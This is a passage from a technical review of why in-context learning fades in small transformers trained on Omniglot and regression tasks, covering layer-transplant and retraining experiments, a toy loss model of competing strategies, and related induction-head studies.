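CIWL requires the network to link 12,800 characters to their labels, but the second layer has only eight heads with eight dimensions each. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads store these links in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. The overlaps do little harm if few features are active at once, and here each sequence requires a choice between only two labels.

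Two observations led to this idea. On average, all eight heads seemed to do the same thing, and none did it perfectly. Attention to the right label levelled off at about 0.8, whereas the induction heads in the 2024 experiments came closer to full attention. The heads also often disagreed on individual sequences. One might attend to the right label while another attended to the wrong one, which would make sense if the heads divided the associations among themselves in some complicated way.

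In their main test, Singh and colleagues changed the softmax temperature in one head. Dividing the attention scores by a temperature below 1 sharpens the head's attention, so more of it goes to the position with the highest score. When only that head was active, sharpening it improved the network's answers. When all eight heads were active, sharpening one of them often made the network slightly worse. They conclude that the heads' separate contributions do not simply add up, and that the heads' imperfect attention serves a purpose.

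The two effects differ greatly in size. Singh and colleagues plot the probability of the right label, which was between roughly 0.65 and 0.80 for single heads. With all heads active, it stayed between about 0.981 and 0.984 at every temperature they tried. Such a small change is weak support for superposition, and it has a simpler explanation. Training adjusts all the heads together, so altering any one afterwards is likely to do a little damage, however the network stores its associations.

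The comparison with the 2024 experiments is somewhat stronger. The effects of those induction heads did add up, although training had also adjusted the heads together. But the earlier task had only 50 classes with one drawing each, and the networks could solve it only from context. Singh thinks the much larger dataset may explain the difference. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and the interpretation somewhat speculative.

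If the associations do overlap, removing them from a faded network would be difficult. Disabling one head would slightly weaken many associations without cleanly deleting any, and it would also damage the matching and copying that in-context learning needs. Singh and colleagues propose looking for a method that breaks the eight heads down into thousands of simpler ones, each responsible for a single character and its label. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features in other parts of a transformer, and this method would do the equivalent for attention heads.

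## Retraining tests: when in-context learning comes back and when it does not

Swapping in a first half from earlier in training immediately restored in-context learning in the two-layer network. It is harder to tell whether training can rebuild that half. Singh and colleagues ran three relevant retraining experiments, but none started from a complete network whose in-context learning had faded.

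The experiments split the network into the same halves as the swap tests, with one attention layer in each. A donor is a network that supplies one of the halves. CIWL-only data consist of sequences like those in the CIWL test, so only stored associations help.

| Experiment | Starting weights | Frozen | Training data | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard donor | new first half; second half from the end of the standard bursty run | second half | ICL-only | learns quickly | a new network with nothing frozen, which stalls |
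| CIWL-only donor | new first half; second half from various points in a CIWL-only run | second half | ICL-only | learns only if the second half dates from about 9.8 to 31.5 million sequences | earlier and later second halves from the same run |
| Continued training | whole network from various points in the CIWL-only run | nothing | bursty | in-context learning rises briefly from early checkpoints, never from late ones | early against late checkpoints |

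### A new first half with an old second half

The ICL-only data had 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each, with labels reassigned in every sequence. A new network stalled on these data. In their slides, Singh and colleagues mark the plateau at a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context.

In-context learning had emerged quite quickly on bursty data, where CIWL also works. In-context learning therefore developed more easily when it was not the only possible solution. Singh and colleagues suspected that CIWL, as it slowly developed, was building a second layer that in-context learning could use.

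The standard donor supports this, since its second half came from a faded network and, without being retrained, helped the new first half learn quickly.

However, the comparison exaggerates how much this has to do with the lost ability. The new network had to learn everything, including how to copy any of 12,800 labels to the output. The donor could already do this copying, which CIWL needs as much as in-context learning does. In his thesis, Singh treats copying as crucial to explaining why induction circuits form later on some datasets, and suggests that a larger vocabulary makes copying harder.

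The experiment also provides little evidence about how a faded first layer would respond, because the first half of the network was new. The paper describes replacing the second-half weights of a network that otherwise trains from scratch. This implies that the first half started from random weights, but the paper does not specify whether the donor started from the same ones.

This matters because layers from different networks don't work well together. Singh showed this on the simpler 2024 task. He took fully trained first layers from networks with different random seeds, froze each one, and trained a new second layer on top. All the frozen layers worked, but the second layer learned much faster when its starting weights came from the same seed as the frozen layer. A layer can write the same information into the residual stream in many equivalent directions, and the starting weights influence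 which directions it uses.

According to a footnote in the thesis, the CIWL-only donors had the same starting weights as the new networks. If the standard donor did too, part of its benefit could come from the donated weights fitting well with the rest of the new network. A complete faded network would have the same advantage, since its two halves trained together.

### Second halves that had never taken part in in-context learning

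The standard donor had performed in-context learning earlier in its training, which might have permanently shaped the donor's second half. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with donors from a CIWL-only run. In that run's data, matching drawings never gives the answer, so these donors never developed in-context learning.

The second half was reusable only from roughly step 306,000 to step 984,000 of that run, at 32 sequences per step. Second halves taken before or after this period did not let the network learn in context. The early ones were probably still too close to random, and the network could not improve them because they were frozen. Singh and colleagues think the late ones had specialized too strongly in CIWL.

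The two limits were found by binary search, which tests a checkpoint in the middle of a range and narrows the range according to the result. This is efficient, but it assumes that the donors work during a single continuous period. The limits also come from one CIWL-only run and could shift with different starting weights.

The successful donors show that a second layer can be ready for in-context learning without ever having taken part in it. So if a faded network relearned quickly because of its second layer, that would not be evidence that the network had retained something specific to its earlier in-context learning.

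The failures are less informative about complete networks, because the second half was frozen and only the first half could adapt. A late CIWL-only network might still learn in context if training could adjust both halves.

### Why the two kinds of donor differ

At the end of training, the standard donor was reusable and the CIWL-only donor was not. The standard donor's period of in-context learning could explain this, but so could the difference in the two donors' training data.

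| Donor's training data | Donor once learned in context | Donor never learned in context |
|---|---|---|
| Bursty | standard run: reusable at the end | not tested |
| CIWL-only | not tested | CIWL-only run: not reusable at the end |

The difference in data could be enough to explain the result. In a bursty sequence, the drawing before a label always shows the character that the label stands for in training. A record of the drawing and a record recalled from the label therefore identify the same character, so a second layer that can use one is unlikely to lose the ability to use the other.

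In a CIWL-only sequence, the drawing before the right label always shows a different character from the query. Any record of that drawing would mislead the second layer, so training would favour ignoring it. The second layer might also learn to recognize labels directly, as the heads of a one-layer network do, without a record of any character. A new first half would then have difficulty supplying information that this layer could use. Singh and colleagues did not compare the late donors' second layers in enough detail to test these possibilities.

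Singh and colleagues trained a network that could supply the missing case for bursty data. With previous-token attention blocked, it developed CIWL without ever learning in context. Its second half would make an ideal control, because it had the standard training data without the in-context period. If it worked as well as the standard donor, the data alone would explain why the standard donor stayed reusable, but they do not report such a transplant.

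They also removed heads 1, 4 and 7 from the first layer to test another possibility, that the random starting weights already contained most of an in-context circuit. Removing these heads from checkpoints between about 3 and 15 million sequences eliminated in-context learning. But when the heads were absent from the start of training, other heads took over and in-context learning emerged only slightly later. A network whose in-context learning has faded may likewise have several ways to rebuild its previous-token heads, so the return of in-context learning would not show that the original three had recovered.

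### Continuing to train the whole network

In the third experiment, Singh and colleagues switched complete networks from CIWL-only data to ordinary bursty data without freezing any part of them. The networks could now solve the task either way.

Early checkpoints developed in-context learning, but CIWL later replaced it again. Late checkpoints kept using CIWL and never developed in-context learning. So a network that already has a complete CIWL strategy does not develop in-context learning just because the data allow it.

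A likely reason is that such a network makes hardly any errors from which it could learn something else. The gradient of the loss with respect to the right label's output score is

∂L/∂z = p − 1

where p is the probability the network gives to that label. A network that guesses between two labels has p = 0.5 and a gradient of −0.5. With p = 0.98, the gradient is −0.02, which is 25 times smaller. The Adam optimizer partly compensates for small gradients, so their size may not be the whole explanation. The small remaining error may also be easier to reduce by improving CIWL than by building a new circuit.

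More bursty data alone is therefore unlikely to restore in-context learning in a two-layer network where it has faded, since such a network is in much the same state as a late CIWL-only checkpoint. CIWL also stayed saturated throughout the extended standard run.

The result does not predict what would happen on ICL-only data, where CIWL fails and leaves large errors to correct. It also doesn't show a failed revival, because these networks had never learned in context. However, the early checkpoints suggest that a revived ability could be short-lived. If a faded network regained in-context learning and then returned to bursty data, the same competition would resume, and nothing in these experiments suggests a different outcome.

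### A spontaneous return

In the Omniglot experiments, a two-layer network with MLPs came closest to a revival. It regained in-context learning without any change to the bursty data, which had 12,800 characters and only five drawings of each.

This case is hard to interpret because Singh and colleagues show a single run of this kind and do not report in the text how far the score fell or how much it recovered. A network that kept some in-context learning throughout would need a different explanation from one that had lost it completely. The recovery seems to depend on both the architecture and the data, since it did not happen without MLPs or with 20 drawings per character.

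The MLPs may have changed the competition for first-layer heads. Each character had only a quarter as many drawings as in the main experiment, and each MLP had 256 hidden units in which to store associations. If the MLPs gradually took over some of the label recall, the attention heads might have been free to attend to the previous item again. But this is a guess, and it doesn't explain why a network that could recall the labels would benefit from in-context learning.

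Checkpoints from this run could narrow down the cause. Researchers could check whether the same first-layer heads resumed attending to the previous item. They could also swap halves of the network between checkpoints from before and after in-context learning returned. If a first half from after the return restored in-context learning when combined with a second half from the faded period, the recovery would mirror the fade in the network without MLPs.

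If in-context learning can return without help, a researcher who sees it return after adding a penalty cannot be sure that the penalty was responsible. A revival experiment therefore needs a control run that continues training from the same checkpoint without the penalty.

### Induction heads that grew back in a language model

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, saw a much more robust return, although they were trying to prevent it. They wanted to know whether language models can learn from examples without induction heads, and one early attempt was to erase these heads during training.

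Researchers measured each attention head's prefix-matching score on sequences of random tokens that occur twice. The score is the average attention from a token in the repeat to the token that followed its first occurrence. Whenever a head in a model with 160 million parameters scored above 0.3, they replaced that head's weights with new random values and continued training.

The model formed induction heads again. At a slightly lower threshold of 0.25, it had about three times as many as a normally trained model. Erasing the heads had evidently not removed the conditions that produced them.

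The main difference from the Omniglot networks is that copying remains useful for predicting ordinary text. In the data for their larger models, Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of tokens completed a token pair that had already occurred in the context. An induction head can predict such tokens even when they are part of an unfamiliar name. On Omniglot, by contrast, CIWL gives the right label for every bursty sequence once the network has learned the associations.

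Induction heads grew back when the training loss still rewarded copying, and the paper's main experiments confirm how much that reward matters. Billion-parameter models were trained with the copyable tokens excluded from the loss. After 5,000 steps, they repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% under normal training. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead left accuracy at 93.5%.

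The erased model also had a different part of the circuit left. Şahin and colleagues targeted the heads that match and copy, while previous-token heads could survive, the reverse of what happened on Omniglot. When the researchers fed the output of a trained layer with a previous-token head into an otherwise random network, the highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Previous-token information therefore gives random heads a slight tendency to match, but most of the ability has to develop through training.

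Finally, no other strategy had replaced the induction heads in the erased model, so it only had to regrow them. A faded network first has to stop relying on an alternative that works. The language-model result shows that an induction circuit can regrow late in training, but it is weak evidence that a faded one would.

The Adam optimizer keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and their squares. When Şahin and colleagues also erased these averages for the reinitialized heads, training got stuck and the prefix-matching scores of all the heads rose. They do not explain why. When retraining from a checkpoint, the choice to keep or erase these averages could therefore affect the result.

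### Telling a surviving circuit from a good starting point

Fast relearning alone would not show what had survived in a faded network. In a different setting, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (*What Survives the Reset*, 2026) separated the contribution of an induction circuit from other benefits of earlier training. They trained 12-layer language models on one body of text, reset the embeddings and unembedding, and then trained the models on other English text. These models learned faster than new ones.

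To find where the advantage came from, the researchers transplanted parts of an English-trained donor model into randomly initialized models. They then trained each model on 30 million words and measured how much of the donor's improvement in prediction it achieved.

| What the new model received | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% |
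| First layer and six randomly chosen heads | 37% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
| Hand-built induction circuit | 102% |

Replacing the first layer and the six circuit heads in the donor with random weights left only 6% of the advantage, so the induction circuit accounted for most of it. The comparison with randomly chosen heads is especially useful because it measures how much any trained heads would have helped. Singh and colleagues' transplant of the standard second half has no equivalent control.

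The hand-built circuit shows that fast learning does not prove a network has a particular training history. Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit from a few statistics measured on the donor, without copying any of the donor's weights. The circuit had no training history, yet it provided the whole advantage. Similarly, fast relearning on Omniglot would show that a network contains useful parts, but not that those parts are left over from an earlier period of in-context learning.

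Earlier training can also hurt later learning. Starting from donors trained on only a million words led to perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 24% to 51% higher than starting from random weights, after another 10 to 30 million words of training. Similarly, a network whose in-context learning has faded could take longer than a new one to acquire it.

The positions of the heads may also indicate whether retraining reuses an old circuit. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same English donor three times with different data orders and new embeddings. The induction heads formed in nearly the same places each time, whereas three runs from one random model had no induction heads in common. If a faded Omniglot network repeatedly rebuilt its previous-token attention in heads 1, 4 and 7, while comparable networks used other heads, this would suggest it was reusing something specific to the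 old circuit.

### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have taken a complete Omniglot network whose in-context learning (ICL) had faded, trained it briefly on ICL-only data or added weight decay, and compared its recovery with a new network's learning. Anand and colleagues used a similar method when they fine-tuned GPT-2, but they had no earlier checkpoint to show that the model had lost in-context learning.

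A direct test would start from a fully faded checkpoint and leave all the weights free to change. It would mainly measure how many ICL-only sequences the network needs to reach a chosen accuracy, preferably on new characters. Training uses 12,800 of the 12,984 characters in the 2025 dataset, which leaves 184 for this test.

Several comparison networks would be needed, because each removes a different explanation:

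| Comparison network | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| New network with the same starting weights | the total effect of earlier training |
| Network trained equally long on bursty data with previous-token attention blocked, then unblocked | the effect of having once learned in context |
| Faded checkpoints from soon after the fade and from much later | whether the useful remnants decay |
| Faded checkpoint continued on bursty data | whether the ability returns without help |

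The network with blocked attention is the most important of these. A new network stalls on ICL-only data, so almost any network that has learned to recognize characters and copy labels might outperform it. If the faded network recovered no faster than the blocked one, its earlier in-context learning left no measurable benefit.

There are reasons to expect either a fast or a slow recovery. The faded network can already match and copy, and its two halves fit together. But its first-layer heads attend to the label itself, and changing this may be harder than training new heads. If a head gives a share a of its attention to the previous item, the effect of a small change in that item's match score is

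∂a/∂s = a(1 − a)

At the first label, a new head can attend to two positions and gives each about half its attention, so a small change in a position's attention score changes its attention weight by about 0.25 times as much. If a faded head gives the previous item only 1% of its attention, that factor is about 0.01. Adam would make up for some of this difference, but a head that attends almost entirely to other positions could still be slow to change.

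An early drop in the loss would not show that in-context learning had returned. A faded network may assign a high probability to one of the two labels because of associations that no longer apply. If it gave that label a probability of 0.98 and the label was correct half the time, its average loss would be about 1.97. It could reduce this to 0.69 by giving each label a probability of 0.5, without using the context.

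The optimizer could also distort the comparison. Adam's running averages are small after a long period of tiny gradients, so suddenly switching to data with large gradients can produce updates several times larger than a newly started optimizer would make. Restarting the optimizer in every network would make the comparison fairer. Fittschen and colleagues restarted theirs between their two stages of training.

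Retraining a faded network with weight decay would instead test whether the penalty can weaken CIWL, which still works on bursty data, enough to make in-context learning worthwhile. Singh and colleagues showed in 2023 that applying the penalty from the start of training can prevent the fade, but a faded network has already learned the strategy that the penalty was meant to discourage.

In Nguyen and Reddy's model, in-context learning fades when c₃, the factor that shrinks as the MLP memorizes, falls to about the size of the penalty λ on the attention head. Their simulated MLPs could push c₃ below 0.00001. According to the equation that describes the fade, with λ = 0.001, c₃ would have to rise to about 0.0027 to bring the attention head's output strength w back to 1. A penalty on the attention head cannot do this and only makes w smaller. A penalty on the MLP might, if it made the memorized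 answers less accurate. In the two-layer Omniglot network, which has no MLPs, the same heads hold both the stored associations and the reusable parts of the in-context circuit, so a penalty could damage both.

Most of the necessary software exists. *In context learning dynamics in transformers*, from the GitHub account aadityasingh, provides the code for the Omniglot experiments, which can load saved checkpoints and reassign the labels in every sequence. The two-layer networks also take much less computing time to train than the 12-layer ones. The two 12-layer runs for the 2025 paper take about two days on an 80-gigabyte H100 processor.

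## A small mathematical model of the two strategies, and the data that made in-context learning last

A two-layer network that has switched to CIWL keeps using it if training continues on the same bursty data. But its second layer lets a new first layer learn in context quickly once the data change. Singh and colleagues (2025) proposed a small mathematical model that helps explain both results. The model also led them to a change in the training data that kept in-context learning from fading.

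### One loss for two strategies

The model replaces the network with four vectors, which training has to move to fixed target values a\*, b\*, c\* and d\*.

| Vector | Strategy that uses it | Counterpart in the two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| a | in-context learning only | first-layer heads that attend to the previous item |
| b and c | both | the second layer |
| d | CIWL only | first-layer heads that attend to the current item |

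A strategy works only if all three of its vectors are right. Its error is a squared distance between two tensor products, where a ⊗ b ⊗ c is the table of all products of one entry from each vector:

E_ICL = ‖a\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

E_CIWL = ‖d\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

The full loss is

L = (E_ICL + μ₁) × E_CIWL + α ‖a ⊗ d‖²

Because the model multiplies the two errors, one good strategy is enough to make the loss small. If it added them, both strategies would have to be good.

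The constant μ₁ gives CIWL its final advantage. Perfect CIWL makes the whole product zero, but perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of μ₁ × E_CIWL, which training can reduce further by learning CIWL.

The last term represents competition for the first layer. It is zero only if a or d is zero, and α sets its strength. When μ₁ and α are both positive, the loss reaches zero at the CIWL solution, where a = 0 and the other three vectors match their targets.

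### The fade in simulation

Singh and colleagues gave the vectors a, b and c 20 entries each and gave d 160, because larger vectors take longer to learn. They set μ₁ and α to 0.1, drew the starting values from a normal distribution and trained the model by gradient descent.

The loss first stayed on a plateau. Then E_ICL dropped quickly and was close to zero after about 5,000 steps, while d was still developing. As d approached its target, the competition term drove a back to zero and E_ICL rose again. The timing varied across 12 random starts, but the order of events was mostly the same. In some runs the vectors never left the plateau.

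In the simulation, E_CIWL also briefly got worse around the time in-context learning was nearly complete, an effect the researchers had not built in. They then went back to the real transformer's loss curves and found a similar setback on the CIWL test. This match is better evidence for the model than the fade itself, which they had designed the model to reproduce.

They do not fully understand the setback. They suspect that as in-context learning forms, it sets back the partly developed CIWL through the competition term. The shared vectors could also cause the setback, because if d still points partly in the wrong direction when b and c grow, their growth amplifies that error.

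### The same model with single numbers

The model is easier to follow if each vector is a single number and every target is 1. Singh and colleagues did not publish this version, so the calculations here and in the next two subsections are an illustration of their loss, not results from their paper. With μ₁ = α = 0.1,

L = [(1 − abc)² + 0.1] × (1 − dbc)² + 0.1 a²d²

| State | a | b | c | d | Loss | Effect of further training |
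|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | none, because every gradient is zero |
| In-context learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | d grows |
| Both strategies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | a and d both shrink at first |
| CIWL | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

In the second row, the gradient on d is −0.2, so training increases d. Once d is above zero, the competition term pushes a down. If b and c stay at 1, training can move from the in-context solution to CIWL without the loss rising, so in-context learning is a temporary stage.

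The shared parts help explain why that stage occurs at all. When all four numbers are 0.1, the gradient on b is about 0.042 in size, with 0.020 coming from the in-context error and 0.022 from the CIWL error. Learning CIWL therefore roughly doubles the gradient on b, which in-context learning also needs.

At the CIWL solution, nothing pushes a upward. The gradient on a is

∂L/∂a = −2bc(1 − abc)(1 − dbc)² + 0.2ad²

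The first part could increase a, but it is multiplied by the squared CIWL error, which is now zero. The second part pushes any small positive a back towards zero. Even if CIWL is slightly imperfect, with d = 0.98 and b = c = 1, a settles at only about 0.004. More training on the same data therefore doesn't revive in-context learning in this model.

Suppose the data now change so that only the in-context error counts, as with ICL-only data. The loss becomes (1 − abc)², and the gradient on a is

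−2bc(1 − abc)

In the faded state, where a = 0 and b = c = 1, this has size 2. In a new model with a = b = c = 0.1, its size is about 0.02. The faded model starts a hundred times faster because b and c are already in place, while the new one has to develop all three parts together.

The overall saving is less than a hundredfold because the new model speeds up as its parts grow. With very small training steps, and b and c fixed at 1 in the faded model, the new model takes about 4.3 times as long as the faded one to reach abc = 0.9, or about 43 times as long if its numbers start at 0.01 instead of 0.1. So the mathematical model predicts that a faded network could relearn faster than a new one, but not how much faster.

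The revived in-context learning would not last if training returned to the original data. The ICL-only loss does not involve d, so retraining on it ends with all four numbers near 1. When training switches back to the original loss, a and d both shrink at first, but CIWL's remaining advantage lets d recover while a returns to zero.

### Why preventing the fade could be easier than reversing it

The single-number version also suggests what weight decay might do to a faded network. Suppose stored associations need larger weights than in-context learning does, as Singh and colleagues inferred in 2023. A simple way to represent this is to hold b and c at 1 and add a penalty λd² on the CIWL part alone.

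| Penalty λ | Final a, starting from in-context learning | Final a, starting from CIWL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | about 0.95 | about 0.02 |
| 0.12 | about 0.98 | about 0.98 |

Preventing the fade requires a penalty λ of about 0.02, while reversing it requires about 0.115, nearly six times as much. A penalty of 0.05 therefore preserves in-context learning but does not restore it. The thresholds differ because each strategy, once established, reduces the gradient that would build the other.

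These thresholds depend on the chosen constants, so they can't be used to choose λ for a transformer. A real penalty would also shrink the shared parts, so any λ large enough to dislodge CIWL might also damage the rest of the circuit. If the λ that prevents fading fails to restore in-context learning in a faded checkpoint, that result would not rule out recovery with a larger λ.

### Evidence that one strategy starves the other of gradient

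The claim that CIWL removes the push towards in-context learning depends on the assumption that the two errors multiply. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) derive a similar effect from the equations of a simplified transformer.

Their network has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. It learns which token follows another, either from an earlier pair in the context or from an association in its weights. Some tokens are so rare that the network cannot memorize what follows them, and common tokens sometimes have an unusual successor. Musat and colleagues prove that once in-weights learning is in place, the average gradient on the in-context circuit is approximately its original size multiplied by

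f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

Here f_r is the share of rare tokens, and f_v is how often a common token has an unusual successor. The expression is the share of the data that stored associations predict incorrectly or can't predict. If both rates are 10%, the in-context circuit receives 19% of its original gradient, and if both are zero, it receives almost none.

Standard bursty Omniglot data resemble the case where both are zero, because every label is fixed and every character returns many times. The theorem suggests that mixing in some sequences with reassigned labels would restore part of the gradient without replacing the whole training set. It does not show that this would be enough to overcome competition from CIWL.

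In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on Omniglot sequences and randomly swapped the query's label in 20% of them. If a swapped sequence was bursty, they also changed the matching labels in its context. In-context learning appeared with 200, 400 and 600 classes, but it did not appear with those numbers of classes when no labels were swapped.

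Musat and colleagues' analysis supports only part of the toy model. Their in-weights circuit shares no parts with the in-context circuit. It also forms first and delays in-context learning, whereas on Omniglot CIWL develops more slowly and takes over later. They did find an effect of sharing in a three-layer network, where three induction circuits can form. They describe two of these, which use the same previous-token head, as cooperating, and the third as competing with both because it uses the same layers differently.

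### Removing CIWL's advantage

If μ₁ = 0, perfect in-context learning carries no penalty and CIWL has no final advantage. Singh and colleagues saw no fading in any of their 12 simulations with this setting. The faster strategy developed first and stayed, and the competition term drove d to zero.

Testing this in a transformer required data on which in-context learning would eventually be as good as CIWL. CIWL matches the query to a fixed label, but in-context learning has to match it to a different drawing of the same character each time. This variation was suspected of putting in-context learning at a disadvantage, a more specific version of the earlier conjecture about imperfect matching.

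They therefore changed the bursty sequences so that the matching exemplar in the context was the same drawing as the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the training set, so memorizing the labels was as hard as before. The network could still solve every sequence with either strategy.

| Network | Labelled exemplars in the context | Copies of the query | Flip score with ordinary data | Flip score with copies |
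|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no MLPs | 2 | 1 | rises, then falls to about 0 | rises to about 1 and stays there |
| 12 layers, with MLPs | 8 | 3 | rises, then declines without reaching 0 | rises to about 1 with no sign of a decline |

With copies, in-context learning therefore became the dominant strategy, although the data never required it.

The two-layer result is more convincing than the 12-layer one because in-context learning faded completely in the ordinary two-layer network within the same period, about 20 million sequences. The 12-layer runs covered about 400 million sequences, or 12.5 million steps, and in-context learning had not fully faded by then even in the ordinary network. The instructions that aadityasingh published with the code list only two 12-layer runs for this comparison, one for each kind of data. It is too early to conclude that in-context learning would last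 indefinitely in the larger network.

The result agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's model, which also uses exact copies. It narrows the conjecture about imperfect matches, because differences between drawings of the same character seem to matter more than the attention that goes to wrong labels.

### Easier to learn, or better in the end?

Bratulić and colleagues independently found that exact copies of the query make in-context learning on Omniglot stronger and less transient. They trained a GPT-2 network from scratch on sequences with eight labelled images. In 90% of the sequences, the context included the query's class, and in the rest the network had to rely on memory. One copy of the query was enough for in-context learning to emerge.

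In their explanation, the two parts of the circuit depend on each other as it forms. Previous-token heads are useful only if a later head can match the query with what they have recorded, and the later head has nothing to match until they have recorded something. An exact copy makes matching almost trivial, so the previous-token heads can develop first. In their comparison, a clear previous-token head formed only in the network trained with copies.

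This explains why in-context learning starts more easily, but not why it lasts. In the toy model with μ₁ = 0.1, in-context learning fades however quickly it develops, because CIWL is still better in the end. Exact copies probably help in-context learning start by speeding up the circuit's formation, and help it last by removing most of the error that CIWL would otherwise correct.

An early lead can matter more in other networks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a race between circuits in which the network also learns which circuit to rely on. If it learns that choice faster than it learns the circuits, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would eventually have predicted better. Similarly, in the toy model with μ₁ = 0, whichever strategy is established first tends to stay.

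Copies also helped on harder images. Networks trained on photographs from CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, or on textures from DTD, developed in-context learning with copies but not with ordinary bursty sequences. In-weights learning on these datasets was largely unaffected, which suggests that the method need not suppress it as completely as strong weight decay did on Omniglot.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repetition consistently speeds up learning on the training data but risks overfitting to it. In the matched-exemplar setting, a network could learn to find identical drawings without learning to recognize two different drawings of the same character. Bratulić and colleagues' results make this less worrying, since their networks also did well in few-shot tests on classes held out of training.

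### Why the matched data might not revive a faded network

Singh and colleagues used the matched exemplars from the start of training, so their experiment shows that this data can prevent in-context learning from fading. They did not test whether switching a faded network to the matched exemplars would restore it.

The toy model gives a reason to doubt that such a switch would work. Setting μ₁ to zero makes the two strategies equally good, but a model that already uses CIWL has no error left to correct. In the single-number version, the gradient on a is zero at the CIWL solution whether μ₁ is 0.1 or 0, so removing the original cause of the fade does not reverse it.

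The prediction would be different if exact copies made in-context learning strictly better than CIWL. One can represent this by moving the constant to the other error, so that the product becomes

E_ICL × (E_CIWL + μ₂)

With μ₂ = 0.1, the gradient on a at the CIWL solution is −0.2, so in-context learning would grow back and replace CIWL. This could happen in a real network, because finding an identical drawing may be easier than linking 20 different drawings to one label. In experiments so far, in-context learning persists on matched data, which is compatible with either case. Switching a faded checkpoint to matched data would help distinguish the two cases.

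### What the researchers built into the model

The toy model contains no attention, drawings or labels, and Singh and colleagues did not derive it from the equations of a transformer. They chose four of its features to match what they had already observed:

- b and c serve both strategies because the second layer hardly changed during the fade.
- d has eight times as many entries as a because CIWL develops more slowly.
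- μ₁ is positive because CIWL eventually wins.
- The competition term is there because the first-layer heads switch roles.

The simulation shows that these ingredients are enough to produce a fade, but not that they cause the fade in a transformer. The matched-exemplar result is stronger support because the idea for it came from the model before the researchers ran the experiment, although the imperfect-match conjecture alone could also have led to it.

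The model also does not reproduce one of the retraining results. When it is trained only on the CIWL error, b and c settle at values that in-context learning can use, and they stay usable however long training continues. In the real CIWL-only run, the second layer eventually stopped being reusable. The model's shared parts cannot become specialized, so it may overestimate how quickly a network would relearn in-context learning long after losing it.

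The mathematical model also cannot reproduce the spontaneous return of in-context learning in the two-layer network with MLPs, because once it settles at the CIWL solution, every gradient is zero and it stays there.

The competition term depends on the sizes of a and d, not on how much each strategy contributes to the answer, so the two strategies could coexist with little loss if a and d were small and stronger shared parts compensated. In the single-number version, a = d = 0.5 with bc = 2 makes both strategies perfect at a loss of only 0.00625, compared with 0.1 when all four numbers are 1. The two-layer experiments give no evidence that transformers can avoid the conflict this way, since a first-layer head that attends to the previous item has less attention left for the current one.

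## Regression and Markov-chain transformers: partial recovery by weight projection

In the toy model, a network that has switched to stored associations has no error left from which to relearn in-context learning. Instead of retraining the network, researchers can edit its weights directly to remove what it has memorized. They have tried this on small transformers that learn linear regression from examples. In-context learning fades similarly in these networks, and exact formulas exist for the best predictions with and without memorized tasks.

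### Regression with a fixed set of tasks

Each sequence contains pairs of an input x and an output y, followed by one more input whose output the network must predict. All pairs in a sequence follow the same rule, y = w·x plus noise, where the vector of slopes w is the task. Before training, the experimenter draws M tasks from a normal distribution, and every training sequence uses one of them. The inputs are new in each sequence, so the network can't memorize whole sequences, but it can memorize the M tasks. In-context learning here means predicting well on a task outside that set.

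Ridge regression estimates the slopes from the context alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs in the context, y holds their outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other estimate does better on average when tasks come from the whole normal distribution. The memorizing solution instead averages the M stored tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the context:

ŵ = Σ p_m w_m, with p_m proportional to exp(−Σ (y_i − w_m·x_i)² / 2σ²)

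This resembles context-constrained in-weights learning on Omniglot, because the context only helps to select from what the weights already store.

Suppose there is one slope to estimate, the training tasks have slopes of +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The context contains one observation, x = 1 and y = 0.5.

- Ridge regression gives 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.
- The memorizer compares two errors. The observation is 0.5 away from what the task +1 predicts and 1.5 away from what −1 predicts, so the weights are proportional to e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 and e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.011. They become 0.982 and 0.018 after rescaling to add up to 1, and the estimate is 0.982 − 0.018 ≈ 0.96.

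If the true slope is 0.5, more data improves ridge regression's estimate but makes the memorizer put more weight on a wrong slope. After four such observations, ridge regression gives 0.47 and the memorizer gives 1.00.

However, the memorizer is better on the training tasks. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated slope after one observation at x = 1, calculated from the two formulas.

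| Solution | Training tasks (+1 and −1) | New tasks from the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Memorizer | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Training rewards only the middle column, so a network that keeps improving on its training tasks will eventually get worse on new ones.

Whether a transformer behaves like ridge regression partway through training depends on the number of tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on tasks with eight slopes and 16 pairs per sequence.

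| Number of training tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| very few | goes straight to the memorizer |
| 6 or 8 | turns slightly towards ridge regression, then goes to the memorizer |
| 16 to 128 | approaches ridge regression, then moves to the memorizer |
| 182 or 256 | approaches ridge regression, then ends between the two |
| 362 or more | approaches ridge regression and stays there |

The third row is the counterpart of the fade on Omniglot.

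### Finding the directions that memorization uses

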